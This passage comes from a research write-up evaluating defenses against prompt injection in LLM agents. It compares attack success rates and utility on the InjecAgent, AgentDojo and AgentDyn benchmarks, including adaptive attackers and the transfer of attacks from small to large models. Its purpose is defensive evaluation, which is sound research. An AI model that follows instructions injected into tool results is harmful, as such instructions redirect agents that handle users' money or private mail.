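The InjecAgent results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. CoER lowered the attack success rate from 7.5% to zero on the basic version and from 22.7% to 2.0% on the reinforced version, although InjecAgent was not part of its training. With joint training but no final imitation stage, the rate on the reinforced version was 17.4%. These results are evidence only of security, since InjecAgent can't measure utility.

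RETA's case is different again. He and colleagues trained on AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo, which has different tasks but shares the same framework.

### What AgentDyn adds

AgentDyn penalizes defenses that ignore every instruction in a tool result. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests on Gemma, Meta-SecAlign's recipe lowered benign utility by 16 points on AgentDyn and about 7 points on AgentDojo.

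PromptGuard 2, by contrast, hardly changed Gemma's benign utility on AgentDyn, which went from 61.7% to 60.0%, so the classifier rarely mistook helpful instructions for attacks. But when it flags a tool result, it deletes the whole text, including whatever the user needs. Utility under attack fell from 55.5% to 34.1%, and 37.9% of attacks still succeeded. Utility must be measured both with and without attacks to distinguish the harm from false alarms from the harm from deleting needed text.

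AgentDyn has weaknesses of its own. Its benign utility score is coarse, since each task is worth 1.7 points, and small models such as Llama-3.1-8B complete few of the tasks. If a model rarely reaches the helpful instructions in these tasks, its results don't show whether training has made it too suspicious to follow them. The benchmark is therefore informative mainly for models that complete a good share of its tasks before training, such as Gemma or the larger Qwen models.

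### Do the gains matter for stronger models?

Most of the models in the first table have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also tested several larger models on their main test, which combines AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. They used CoER's adaptive attacker with its parameters frozen. Safe completion here is measured across clean and attacked runs together.

| Model | Benign utility | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacker | Safe completion |
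|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86.0% | 0% | 0.42% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 1.2% | 0.84% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 10.7% | 5.1% | 52.8% |
| CoER (9B) | 79.6% | 0% | 0.25% | 76.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign (8B) | 13.4% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 12.0% |

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 almost always resisted attacks without the training described here, although their developers may have trained them against injections in other ways. CoER made a 9B model about as resistant. Attacks on that model succeeded in 3 of 1,187 cases, compared with 10 for GPT-5.4.

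That doesn't mean CoER's model is more robust than GPT-5.4. The attacker learned by attacking versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so GPT-5.4's figure measures how well attacks developed on a small model transfer to a large one. An attacker trained against GPT-5.4 itself might do much better. CoER's model, however, had learned from demonstrations made under closely related attackers. Against Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the adaptive attacker even succeeded less often than the fixed templates, though the two tests used different sets of cases.

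Zhang and colleagues also tested Lifelong Defender, a model trained to resist jailbreaks in conversation. In the same table, its adaptive ASR was only 2.4%, lower than Qwen3.6-27B's, but it completed just 7.6% of the clean tasks. It was probably too poor an agent to complete either the user's tasks or the attacker's, so its low ASR is weak evidence that it resists injections.

The other results for advanced models, from ToolHazard, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, come from very different attacks. In OpenAI's tests, the ASR for GPT-5.6 alone ranged from under 4% to nearly 50%, a larger difference than many defenses in the first table achieve. These figures therefore can't be used to rank the models or to show that newer ones are safer. They do show that a model can score near zero on a public benchmark and still have serious weaknesses. Better training could still improve stronger models considerably,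 but tests with fixed attacks may no longer be able to measure the improvement.

RAISED's results on Qwen3.8-27B show how little room for improvement those tests leave. Training cut ASR on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%, or about 46 fewer successful attacks in 949 cases, which is a real gain for an agent that handles money or private mail. However, the Spotlighting prompt did equally well there without any training, so fixed attacks can't show whether training this model was worthwhile.

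The untrained model's ASR was already low, whereas Peng and colleagues measured 26.7% for the earlier Qwen3.6-27B, even with the user's request repeated after each tool result. Part of the difference may come from their test, which put tool results in a message role that the untrained model had never seen. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, may also have improved the model's resistance between versions, either in general or against AgentDojo's default attack, which has been public since 2024. Testing with a new attack would help distinguish these explanations. For models that already resist the fixed attacks, the more useful experiment is to train the same model with and without injections, then give attackers equal resources to adapt to each version.
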